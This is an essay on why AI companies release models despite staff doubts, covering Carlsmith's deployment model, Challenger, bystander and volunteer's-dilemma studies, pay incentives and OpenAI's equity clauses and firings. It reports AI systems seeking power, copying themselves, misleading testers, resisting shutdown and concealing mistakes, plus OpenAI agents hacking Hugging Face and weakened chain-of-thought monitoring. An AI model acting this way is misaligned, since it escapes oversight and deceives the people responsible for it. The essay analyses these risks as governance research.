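# Why organizations release AI systems that their own staff doubt

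## How a company decides to release an AI system

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its managers have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to put to use, and some of their own employees may disagree with the decision. A staff doubt here means a belief among employees with relevant knowledge that a system is not safe enough for the step the company plans. Companies can go ahead despite such doubts even when nobody involved wants harm.

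Writers on AI risk often treat the release of systems that staff doubt as separate from the technical problem of building a safe system. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the dangers into malicious use, races between developers, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Under organizational risks they list companies that neglect safety research or suppress internal concerns, and they cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as precedents. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace organizational failures to unsafe deployment choices and fragmented responsibility. The categories overlap because a company in a race has more reason to dismiss doubts, and those doubts matter more if the system could escape control.

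### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked why anyone would deploy an AI agent that will go on to seek power, or try to keep it, against its designers' intentions. This behavior, called misaligned power-seeking, results from a problem with the objectives the agent pursues. Such an agent might copy itself to outside computers, mislead its testers or resist shutdown, since resources and continued operation help with almost any objective.

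Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the world, even if that influence comes through people who follow its instructions. He acknowledges that deployment is often a series of small decisions, each giving the system a little more freedom to act, but he treats it as a single point to keep the argument simple.

He has good reasons to expect caution. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would not fly, rather than die in crashes all the time. A cleaning robot that kills cats will not sell. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. For the worst dangers, self-preservation should also provide some caution, because everyone who helps to make a doomsday virus has a strong interest in keeping it in the laboratory.

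Carlsmith worries about AI systems that do well in every test and look worth having. He does not expect companies to deploy systems that blatantly misbehave. He compares the systems that worry him to engineered chimpanzees in a laboratory, cleverer than humans, that scientists keep cooperative with food and entertainment. If a pandemic breaks out and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine, someone will have them do it, and afterward people will use them to win elections and make money.

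He divides the decision into two parts. The first is what the decision-makers believe about the system's safety, which depends on how much effort they put into testing, how good their tools are, how closely the tests resemble real use, what they learned from earlier failures, and whether the system is deceiving them. The second is the benefits and drawbacks they see in deploying it, both if it is safe and if it is not. Profit, power, prestige, the momentum of scientific progress, the wish to keep up with a competitor and the hope of curing diseases favor deployment, while fear of a failed product, of lawsuits and regulators, and of harm to themselves or the public discourages it. Some of the benefits arrive even if the system is unsafe, because a company can earn money from a model for some time before it misbehaves, and its managers may expect to contain the misbehavior.

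Carlsmith draws all this as a diagram, but a stripped-down version fits in one line. Let $p$ be the probability that the decision-makers give to the system being unsafe, $G$ the gain they expect if it is safe, and $L$ the loss they expect if it is not. Compared with shelving the system, deployment looks worthwhile to them when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

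If they think the loss would be nineteen times the gain, they will deploy at any $p$ below 5%. Instead of shelving the system, real decision-makers can also run more tests or retrain it, which reduces $G$ somewhat but gives them a better estimate of $p$. Carlsmith calls his version a toy model and does not assume that anyone does the calculation.

He acknowledges that beliefs and priorities will differ among the people involved, but "for simplicity" he treats the decision-makers "as unified". That is reasonable for his purpose, which is to ask whether anyone will deploy a dangerous system. Explaining the decision from inside the organization requires dropping this assumption, because different people estimate or bear each quantity in the inequality. A tester who has spent weeks trying to break the model may have the best estimate of $p$. Executives and investors see $G$ most clearly. Much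 of $L$ would fall on people outside the company. If the tester's $p$ is 10%, the chief executive's is 2%, and the two agree on the 5% threshold, the company deploys the system even though both have reasoned correctly from their own estimates.

### From training run to release

Releases follow a similar path at different companies, though the details vary. The first step is a training run, the long and costly computation that produces or improves a model. Testers then check the model for dangerous abilities and signs of bad behavior. In a safety review, staff compare the findings with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release can continue. Meanwhile, product staff are already working on prices, computing capacity, customers and a release date. Executives decide whether to release the model, usually on someone's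 recommendation, and the board or one of its committees oversees them. The record gets shorter at each handover, so the executives and board know the model mostly through summaries.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for a model: research in isolated computing environments, internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work, and external deployment to customers. Before a model advances to the next stage, it needs a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting judgments and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording leaves open how often either does so. The process can stop a launch. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

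The company had tightened these rules after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July. Five years earlier, Carlsmith had called this kind of event "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of the environment that should contain it and gains influence on the world before anyone has chosen to give it any. The release process doesn't protect against this, because no one decides to release the system.

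Carlsmith's definition of deployment covers both public release and internal use. A public release has a date, customers and press coverage. Internal use can start quietly, with a model that outsiders may not know exists and that may have access to the company's own code and computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that misalignment the company knows about, or that shows up only in particular contexts, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use. This is the company's assessment of its own models, and it concerns misaligned systems rather than malicious customers. If it is right, the more dangerous step may already have been taken when staff raise doubts only before the public launch.

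Anthropic has a separate review before internal deployment. People disagree about how firmly such reviews bind a company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a supplement to its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require companies to assess the risks before they begin training or internal deployment, and to let regulators block either one as well as a commercial release.

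The same article describes a decision made before training began. Anthropic moved the training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards first. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". They can do this only if someone notices the problem and the people with the power to hold the model back hear about it and act.

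### Four ways a doubt can fail to stop a launch

Staff doubts can have no effect on a release because nobody voices them. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the firings and the way the company communicated them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had fired them "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". They dispute this. Colleagues could be afraid on either account, because their fear depends on what they believe happened. But three dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses to that fear, and nobody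 can count doubts that people keep to themselves. There is also evidence of openness, since by the letter's count 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. I'd guess that signing a petition with so many others is easier than objecting alone to your own team's launch.

Doubts can also fail to reach senior managers after someone has voiced them. On the eve of the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that the cold made the launch risky. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that managers had broken the rules on passing safety concerns up the hierarchy. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later checked NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed them (*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, 1998). If she is right, a warning can fail to reach the top even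 when everyone follows the rules.

In other cases, the people in charge hear the doubts and judge the risk acceptable. Sometimes they are right, since staff doubts can be mistaken, and a company that stopped for every one might never release anything. But their judgment can go wrong gradually. Before each shuttle flight, NASA's work groups had to find every component an "Acceptable Risk". The group responsible for the booster rockets kept reaching that finding even though boosters kept coming back damaged. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

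Finally, decision-makers can agree with their staff that the system may well be unsafe and release it anyway because of what they stand to gain. Carlsmith does not rule this out even when their own lives are at stake, since people have knowingly risked death for power, glory and scientific discovery.

An outsider may be unable to tell whether executives judged a risk acceptable or overrode a warning, because both decisions can end with the same meeting and the same signature. They differ in what the executives believed. Executives who judge a risk acceptable have heard the tester's estimate and settled on a $p$ below their threshold in the inequality. When they override a warning they believe, $p$ is high, but they count the loss as small, perhaps because most of it would fall on others. If testers stay silent or their warnings get lost on the way up, their estimate never informs the executives'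 $p$.

### Calculation or drift

There are two competing explanations for launches of this kind. In the first, managers are what Robert Kagan and John Scholz called "amoral calculators" in 1984. They compare the gains from a harmful act with the penalty, discounted for the chance of escaping it, and go ahead if the gains are larger. In the second, well-meaning people make a series of choices that each seem sensible, and the organization gradually reaches a decision that none of them would have made in one step.

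Vaughan cites two real examples of the calculator. In a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment, executives said they had known that their collusion was illegal and harmful. By her account, Ford also compared, in writing, the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the lives that would be lost in accidents without a redesign, and kept producing the car.

Such people may be uncommon. Vaughan reports that Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence of a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. The sample is small and comes from outside business, and people who weigh a crime carefully may also avoid writing down their reasoning. But interview studies also suggest that such weighing is uncommon, and one researcher concluded that managers mostly "do not think in deterrence terms". Research on how managers assess risk found that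 they look at a few key values instead of all possible outcomes, and that they take fewer risks when the stakes are greater. This last finding gives some support to Carlsmith's expectation of caution, provided that managers see how great the stakes are.

Both explanations have been applied to the Challenger launch. The commission found schedule pressure, broken rules and managers who had overruled engineers. This suggested a calculated decision, and Vaughan recalls that the press made that the conventional wisdom. She began with the same suspicion of organizations, but after going through interviews, hearing transcripts and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, she concluded that the launch was a "mistake, not misconduct". In her view schedule pressure played a critical part, but the people under it believed, after years of flights and engineering analysis, that the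 boosters were safe enough to fly.

I find drift a better starting point than calculation for explaining what AI companies do. A calculating company breaks a rule and hopes to get away with it. A company that releases a model over staff doubts may break no rule, because much of the standard it has to meet is its own safety framework, which it wrote and can revise. Calculation is still possible, and the money at stake makes it tempting. The two explanations also call for different remedies. A larger fine gives a calculating company more reason to comply, but as Vaughan argues, the threat of punishment does little to deter people who do not think they are doing anything dangerous.

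## Shared responsibility and the silence of people who have doubts

Employees who care about safety can keep a doubt to themselves because they expect someone else to raise it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. It requires neither bad motives nor pressure from above, so it could be one way well-meaning people end up with a bad launch. But the famous version of the idea, in which a crowd of witnesses does nothing, overstates the evidence.

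### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese, a young woman, in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments and that none had called the police. Later researchers have questioned that story, but it prompted an experiment, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, believing they were in a group discussion about college life. The experimenter said he would not be listening. All the other voices were recordings.

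One of the speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die, and choked. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

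| People thought to have heard the seizure | Students tested | Reported it before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person would report it before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column comes from a formula in a footnote to the paper. If each of $n$ people reports with probability $P$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-P)^n$. By the end of the seizure, the larger number of people almost exactly makes up for each person's lower willingness to report. But help comes later in a larger group. After 45 seconds, there was about a 50% chance that a lone listener had gone for help, and no chance that anyone in a group of five had. At a company with a launch date, a late warning may do no more good than no warning.

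The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané think they were still undecided, caught between the shame of doing nothing and the fear of making fools of themselves or ruining the experiment. Personality tests did not predict who would help, and students who believed others were listening said this had not affected them. If employees are like this, a company can't rule out the problem by hiring conscientious people or asking them whether they would speak up.

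An employee can raise a doubt about a model without knowing how to fix it, just as these students only had to tell someone who could treat the victim. But the groups of 13 students were small, and they spoke with strangers over an intercom, so the results may not apply to an office.

### Does anyone help in the end?

Many later studies have repeated the basic finding. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when the risk of helping was physical, and when the bystanders knew each other.

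In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, the presence of another person made much less difference to whether people helped when the danger was greater. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants witnessed a man turning violent toward a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, 44% of those sitting alone and 40% of those sitting with someone else went to help.

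AI staff know their colleagues, which should make them readier to act. But the danger of a model that has passed its tests is abstract, and the risks of objecting are social and professional rather than physical. Under either condition, people tend to leave it to others to act.

Outside the laboratory, someone usually steps in when a public conflict breaks out. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in *Would I be Helped?*. The conflicts ranged from animated arguments to serious violence, and at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened, so most did nothing even though the victim usually got help.

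The study counted a calming gesture as an intervention, and its cameras covered city centers with many bars. It measured only whether anyone helped, so it doesn't show whether each person would have been readier to help if alone. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that large groups stand by and watch. They are difficult to apply to an AI company because everyone near a street fight can see it, while staff may have to work out from a table of test results that there is a problem.

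### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the bystander's problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, but anyone who volunteers ends up worse off than those who don't, so each person would rather leave it to somebody else.

Suppose $N$ employees have noticed the same fault in a model, and each can speak up or stay silent. Anyone who speaks loses $c$. If at least one speaks, every employee gains $b$, which is larger than $c$; otherwise nobody gains anything. An employee who knew what the others would do would speak only if none of them would. If the employees are alike and can't consult each other, the standard solution is for each to speak with some probability, set so that speaking and staying silent leave an employee equally well off on average.

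Let $q$ be the probability that any one of them stays silent. Speaking always pays $b-c$. Silence pays $b$ unless all $N-1$ colleagues are silent too. The two are equal when

$$b-c = b\,(1-q^{N-1}), \quad \text{so} \quad q^{N-1}=\frac{c}{b}.$$

The chance that nobody at all speaks is therefore

$$q^N=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}.$$

If the cost of speaking is a fifth of the gain ($c/b = 0.2$), an employee who is the only one to know always speaks. With two employees, each speaks 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks is 4%. With ten, each speaks about 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks is about 17%. With a hundred, each speaks less than 2% of the time, so the chance that nobody speaks is nearly 20%.

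A group of a hundred is more likely to stay silent than a pair. Whatever the size of the group, the chance that all your colleagues stay silent has to settle at 20%, because if it were higher, everyone would want to speak, and if it were lower, no one would. In a pair, you and your colleague each have a 20% chance of staying silent, so the chance that you both do is 4%. In a group of a hundred, you are almost certain to stay silent yourself, so the chance that everyone does is only slightly below 20%.

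The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone has noticed the fault, that they all choose at the same moment without talking, and that one person speaking up is enough. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational person should do only in the version of the game where the players can communicate freely. Two colleagues who discuss a fault, for example, can agree on which of them will report it.

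The model's prediction also fails when everyone knows that one particular person is responsible for speaking. The game has other solutions in which one person speaks and the rest stay silent, and naming someone selects one of these. In the model, this cuts the chance that all ten people stay silent from 17% to zero. In a real company, it works only if the named person hears about the fault and can bear the consequences of objecting. Otherwise naming someone can make things worse, because the others have stopped watching for faults. Other industries therefore give such people formal power to stop the work.

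If managers ignore a single objector, speaking up alone may harm an employee and achieve nothing. The gain $b$ also includes only what the employee personally cares about. Someone who thinks first of their own job may find that $c$ is larger than $b$, and will stay silent even if they are the only witness.

### Real groups do better than the model

Experiments support part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. In another experiment, Campos-Mercade, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, found that individuals helped later and less often in larger groups, but the person in need got help sooner.

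One explanation is that people differ. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, supposes that some people plan for the worst case, so they assume that nobody else will act and always act themselves. A large enough group will contain at least one of them. Most large workplaces probably have someone like this.

Whether a group does better than a single witness depends on how many people would act alone. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) models two types of people, those who would act if it were up to them and those who never would. With $c/b$ at 0.2 for the willing type, if 95% of employees are willing, a single witness stays silent 5% of the time, while everyone in a group of ten stays silent about 17% of the time, because the willing ones leave it to each other. If only 30% are willing, a single witness stays silent 70% of the time, but the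 whole group of ten still stays silent only about 17% of the time.

He tested the idea by letting participants give up €3 of their €10 so that a stranger would receive €5. One person alone was more reliable than a group when most people in the pool had been willing to pay on their own, but groups did better when most had been unwilling. He also looked at 80 earlier studies of helping, in which the victim had done better with a lone bystander in 32 and with a group in 48. The victim's chances were equal in the two cases when about 80% of people would help if alone.

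Campos-Mercade applies this to whistleblowing. A group of witnesses is more likely to report wrongdoing than a single witness when few employees would risk retaliation, but less likely when most would. In an AI company, diffusion of responsibility should therefore do the most harm in a safety team whose members would each have spoken up alone. In a product team where hardly anyone would object, it is better for more people to know.

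In the most relevant experiment, which resembled a workplace, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people on an online labor market to rate user comments for hate speech. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* reports the results. After the first round, the workers were told that each team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments, and that everyone in the team would get a €0.90 bonus if someone agreed. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. About 93% could recall their team's size afterward, so most had noticed it.

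Team size did matter in a follow-up experiment, in which the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus. A sense of purpose seems to have stopped people in the earlier experiment from calculating what others would do. Workers were also more likely to volunteer if they expected someone else to, the opposite of what free riders would do. That gives some reason to hope that one employee's objection will encourage others, but also to worry that people will stay silent in a meeting if no one else objects. However, objecting to a launch can annoy a great many people, unlike rating comments for a few minutes.

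Together, these studies suggest that if everyone on a large staff sees the same clear danger, at least one person is likely to speak up. Silence is easier to explain when each person sees only part of the danger and judging the whole is nobody's job.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). It is unfair to blame the person at the top if that person could not have known, and blaming the whole organization leaves no individual responsible. Thompson proposed still judging individuals, by asking whether each one's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

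His problem is related to the bystander's but different. Bystanders know there is an emergency and hope that someone else will deal with it. In an organization where many people contribute to a decision, each may do their own part properly and believe that the decision belongs to somebody else.

In one of the best-documented cases, General Motors approved an ignition switch in 2002 that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers heard of stalling Chevrolet Cobalts around the time the car went on sale in 2004, but the company didn't begin its recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

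The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated the delay for the company's board. His 2014 report describes a problem that went from one committee to another for years. Witnesses repeatedly told him that they had raised the issue or proposed a fix, and that some other group had then failed to act on it. He could not establish who had made the decisions. Employees spoke of the "GM nod", when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out, and the "GM salute", when people crossed their arms and pointed outward at others to show that the responsibility lay elsewhere.

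Diffusion of responsibility explains only part of what happened. For years the engineers treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they did not understand that the airbags would not fire with the ignition off. One engineer had approved the original switch even though it failed the company's specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger version without changing the part number, which misled later investigators. Thompson's questions about individuals can therefore be partly answered in this case. But a misunderstanding that could have been corrected in a week lasted for years, partly because no committee had to settle the matter before passing it on.

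The release of an AI model can go the same way. A tester might find that a new model sometimes conceals its mistakes, write this up, and leave the safety reviewers to decide how much it matters. The reviewers know that an outside group has also tested the model and raised no alarm. That group had two weeks, tested only for the dangers it had agreed to cover, and assumed that the company's staff were covering the rest. The executives receive a file with three approvals and reasonably conclude that three sets of people have judged the model safe, although none of them has.

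Guha points out that a panel of experts also faces a volunteer's dilemma, since each member can rely on a colleague who pays more attention. In a hypothetical panel of three independent reviewers who each catch 80% of serious faults, the three together miss fewer than 1%. If each relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only 40%, together they miss about 22%, which is more than the 20% a single careful reviewer would miss. Reviewers of AI systems are also rarely independent, because they often work from the same test results and will miss whatever those tests miss.

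Loose wording in a company's rules makes it easier to rely on others in this way. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review a safety judgment, so the staff who wrote the judgment can assume the group will check it, while the group can assume it doesn't have to. It isn't publicly known whether this has happened. AI companies have an advantage over General Motors because some of their staff know that safety review is their whole job.

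### Who feels entitled to object

Interviews suggest that many people who build AI systems think of safety as someone else's decision. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Companies' guidelines for responsible AI asked engineers to consider what harm their systems might do, but the engineers often felt that such questions were outside their power, their abilities or their role. Their situation was an example of the problem of many hands, since they made components and other people would combine them into products and decide how those were used.

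Other engineers know that something is wrong but feel unable to change it. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder and other colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work, which ranged from small bugs to whether their industry should exist. Job insecurity and employers' incentives limited what the practitioners could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved. The researchers concluded that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough if they have no power to act on them. Diffusion of responsibility does not describe these people well, because they had not left the matter to anyone else.

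A company can try to solve the problem by making ethics somebody's job. Ali, Christin and colleagues studied employees with that job in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These employees struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches and to show results in the numbers that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. The researchers found that individuals who raised a problem bore the risk of doing so themselves.

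These studies cover technology workers in general and predate most of frontier AI companies' current release rules, and people with complaints may be more willing to give interviews. The studies still raise a problem for the remedy that the volunteer's dilemma suggests, which is to name a responsible person. Everyone then knows who should speak, but the negative consequences of speaking fall mainly on that person.

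## What employees gain from a launch and lose by objecting

An employee who objects to a launch may lose a promotion, a job or shares worth a lot of money. In the volunteer's dilemma, these losses are part of $c$, the cost of speaking up. But pay matters even before anyone objects, because it influences how people spend their working hours and therefore whether they notice that something is wrong.

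### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how a company should pay someone who has several duties when it can measure only some of them. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

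Managers at an AI company can count the features a team has shipped and the revenue those features bring in. Good safety work is hard to describe in a performance review because often the result is that nothing goes wrong.

Suppose an employee puts effort $t_1$ into launch work and $t_2$ into safety work. The personal cost of this effort, $C(t_1+t_2)$, depends only on the total, so an hour of one is as tiring as an hour of the other. The company needs both but sees only a rough measure of launch work, $x=t_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck with variance $\sigma^2$. It pays a wage of $\alpha x+\beta$, in which $\beta$ is a fixed salary and $\alpha$ is the strength of the reward for launch work. To the employee, the job is worth

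$$\alpha t_1+\beta-C(t_1+t_2)-\tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

The last term reflects people's dislike of having their pay depend on luck, and $r$ measures how strong that dislike is. Neither this term nor the salary depends on how the employee divides their time. An hour of launch work earns $\alpha$, while an hour of safety work takes the same effort and earns nothing. So if $\alpha$ is above zero, the employee does no safety work. If $\alpha$ is zero, they don't mind how they divide their time and may as well do what the company asks.

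Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the company can measure one task well and employees would respond to a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that would take time away from it.

Most people who work on safety care about it, so a more realistic example should include that. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week, spending $s$ of them on safety and the rest on launch work. Each hour of launch work is worth $\alpha$ dollars to them in bonuses and better promotion prospects. Safety work gives them satisfaction worth $60s-s^2$ dollars, so the first hours are the most satisfying. They are best off when $s=(60-\alpha)/2$. Suppose also that the week's work is really worth $200\sqrt{t_1t_2}$ dollars to the company.

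| Reward per hour of launch work | Hours on safety | Hours on launch work | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |
| $40 | 10 | 30 | about $3,460 |
| $60 | 0 | 40 | $0 |

Doubling the reward from $20 to $40 increases launch work by half, and managers can see the increase. The company is worse off, but it may not find out for years. The bottom row is too pessimistic, since a launch with no safety work can still earn money for a while.

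If the company tried to measure and reward safety too, for instance with a bonus when a model passes its safety tests, staff would have a reason to train the model just to pass those tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case, in which a South Carolina teacher was caught giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

Their other remedy is to split the work into separate jobs. One employee gets the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards for doing them, and another gets the rest, with weaker rewards. AI companies do something like this when they set up safety teams. It works only if the safety team's pay doesn't depend on launches, but AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, whose value can depend on launches.

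### Stock options and product recalls

Some of the evidence that pay affects safety comes from makers of food, drugs and medical devices. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. According to Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, they compared the proportion of each chief executive's pay that came as stock options over two years with the company's product recalls in the following year. A stock option gains value when the share price rises but costs its holder nothing when it falls. Recalls were more likely at companies where options made up more of the chief executive's pay.

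*Stock options* (2016), a blog post that quotes press coverage of the study, reports that raising options from 25% to 75% of a chief executive's pay increased the probability of a later recall by 35%. This is presumably a relative increase, which would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, notes that the recalls included products that could kill or seriously injure people.

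The study found a correlation, which may arise because boards that want bold products also like to pay in options. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and almost absent for founders. Founders still run several of the leading AI companies, so the finding would be reassuring if it applied to them. Adam Wowak also thought that ordinary shares might encourage more balanced decisions, because people who own shares lose money when a gamble fails, but the study did not test this.

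An engineer at a company with thousands of employees has little effect on the share price, so owning shares probably doesn't change how most employees work from day to day. It could matter more to someone whose objection could delay a major launch. If the delay lowered the share price by 1%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000, even if the objection was correct.

### Problems that managers learn not to own

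Career incentives can discourage objections even where employees own no shares. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies about how people got ahead. He found that superiors tended to take the credit and pass details and blame down to subordinates. A manager could improve a plant's figures by putting off maintenance, win a promotion and leave the breakdown to a successor. Managers learned to avoid knowing about some problems, because anyone who raised a problem might be held responsible for it and would make the boss responsible too.

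Jackall told managers about an executive who had discovered financial manipulation at his company, refused to let the matter drop and lost his job. Many of the managers thought he had been foolish. Interviews like these can't establish how common that attitude is, and the managers Jackall interviewed worked in older industries with slower product cycles.

A manager at an AI company who ships a model can point to it at the next review, while one who held a model back can rarely prove that it would have done harm. Little public evidence shows how frontier AI companies decide promotions, so it is hard to say how much this matters. There is more evidence on how safety work competes for resources. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in 2024. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was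 short of computing power, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power.

In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the lawmakers took this account from the *New York Times*, so it is third-hand. If it is accurate, the executives prioritized the release date, which they could measure, over the quality of the monitoring.

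### Shares in an AI company

Staff at AI companies have an unusual amount of money at stake. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors, an average of about $11 million each. According to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*, around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Employees had to wait two years before selling.

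*OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) describes another sale that year, in which OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. The valuation had been $157 billion at the time of a smaller sale in November 2024, although part of the increase is new money from investors. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June 2026 for a possible stock-market listing, and insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO* describes Anthropic as being in a similar position. By that month, staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

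Employees usually have to stay for a set time before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Anyone who resigns or loses their job before then forfeits the unvested shares. Objecting therefore puts more money at risk just before a vesting date or a share sale, and two people with the same doubt can stand to lose very different amounts depending on when they joined.

After employees sell shares, the same money can make them more independent. Someone with $11 million can afford to be fired, and if they have sold most of their shares, they also lose less when a launch is delayed. Recent hires whose shares have not vested may have the most to lose, and recent hires also have the least influence.

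### Buying silence on the way out

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, did not sign. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

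After the story came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise, which shows that publicity can make a company give up a strong incentive for silence within days. But a clause like this can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it, and the public can't know what they would otherwise have said.

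### The dismissals of autumn 2026

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had been trying to keep its models open to inspection. Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and staff read them to catch misbehavior. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing designs in which models would write out less.

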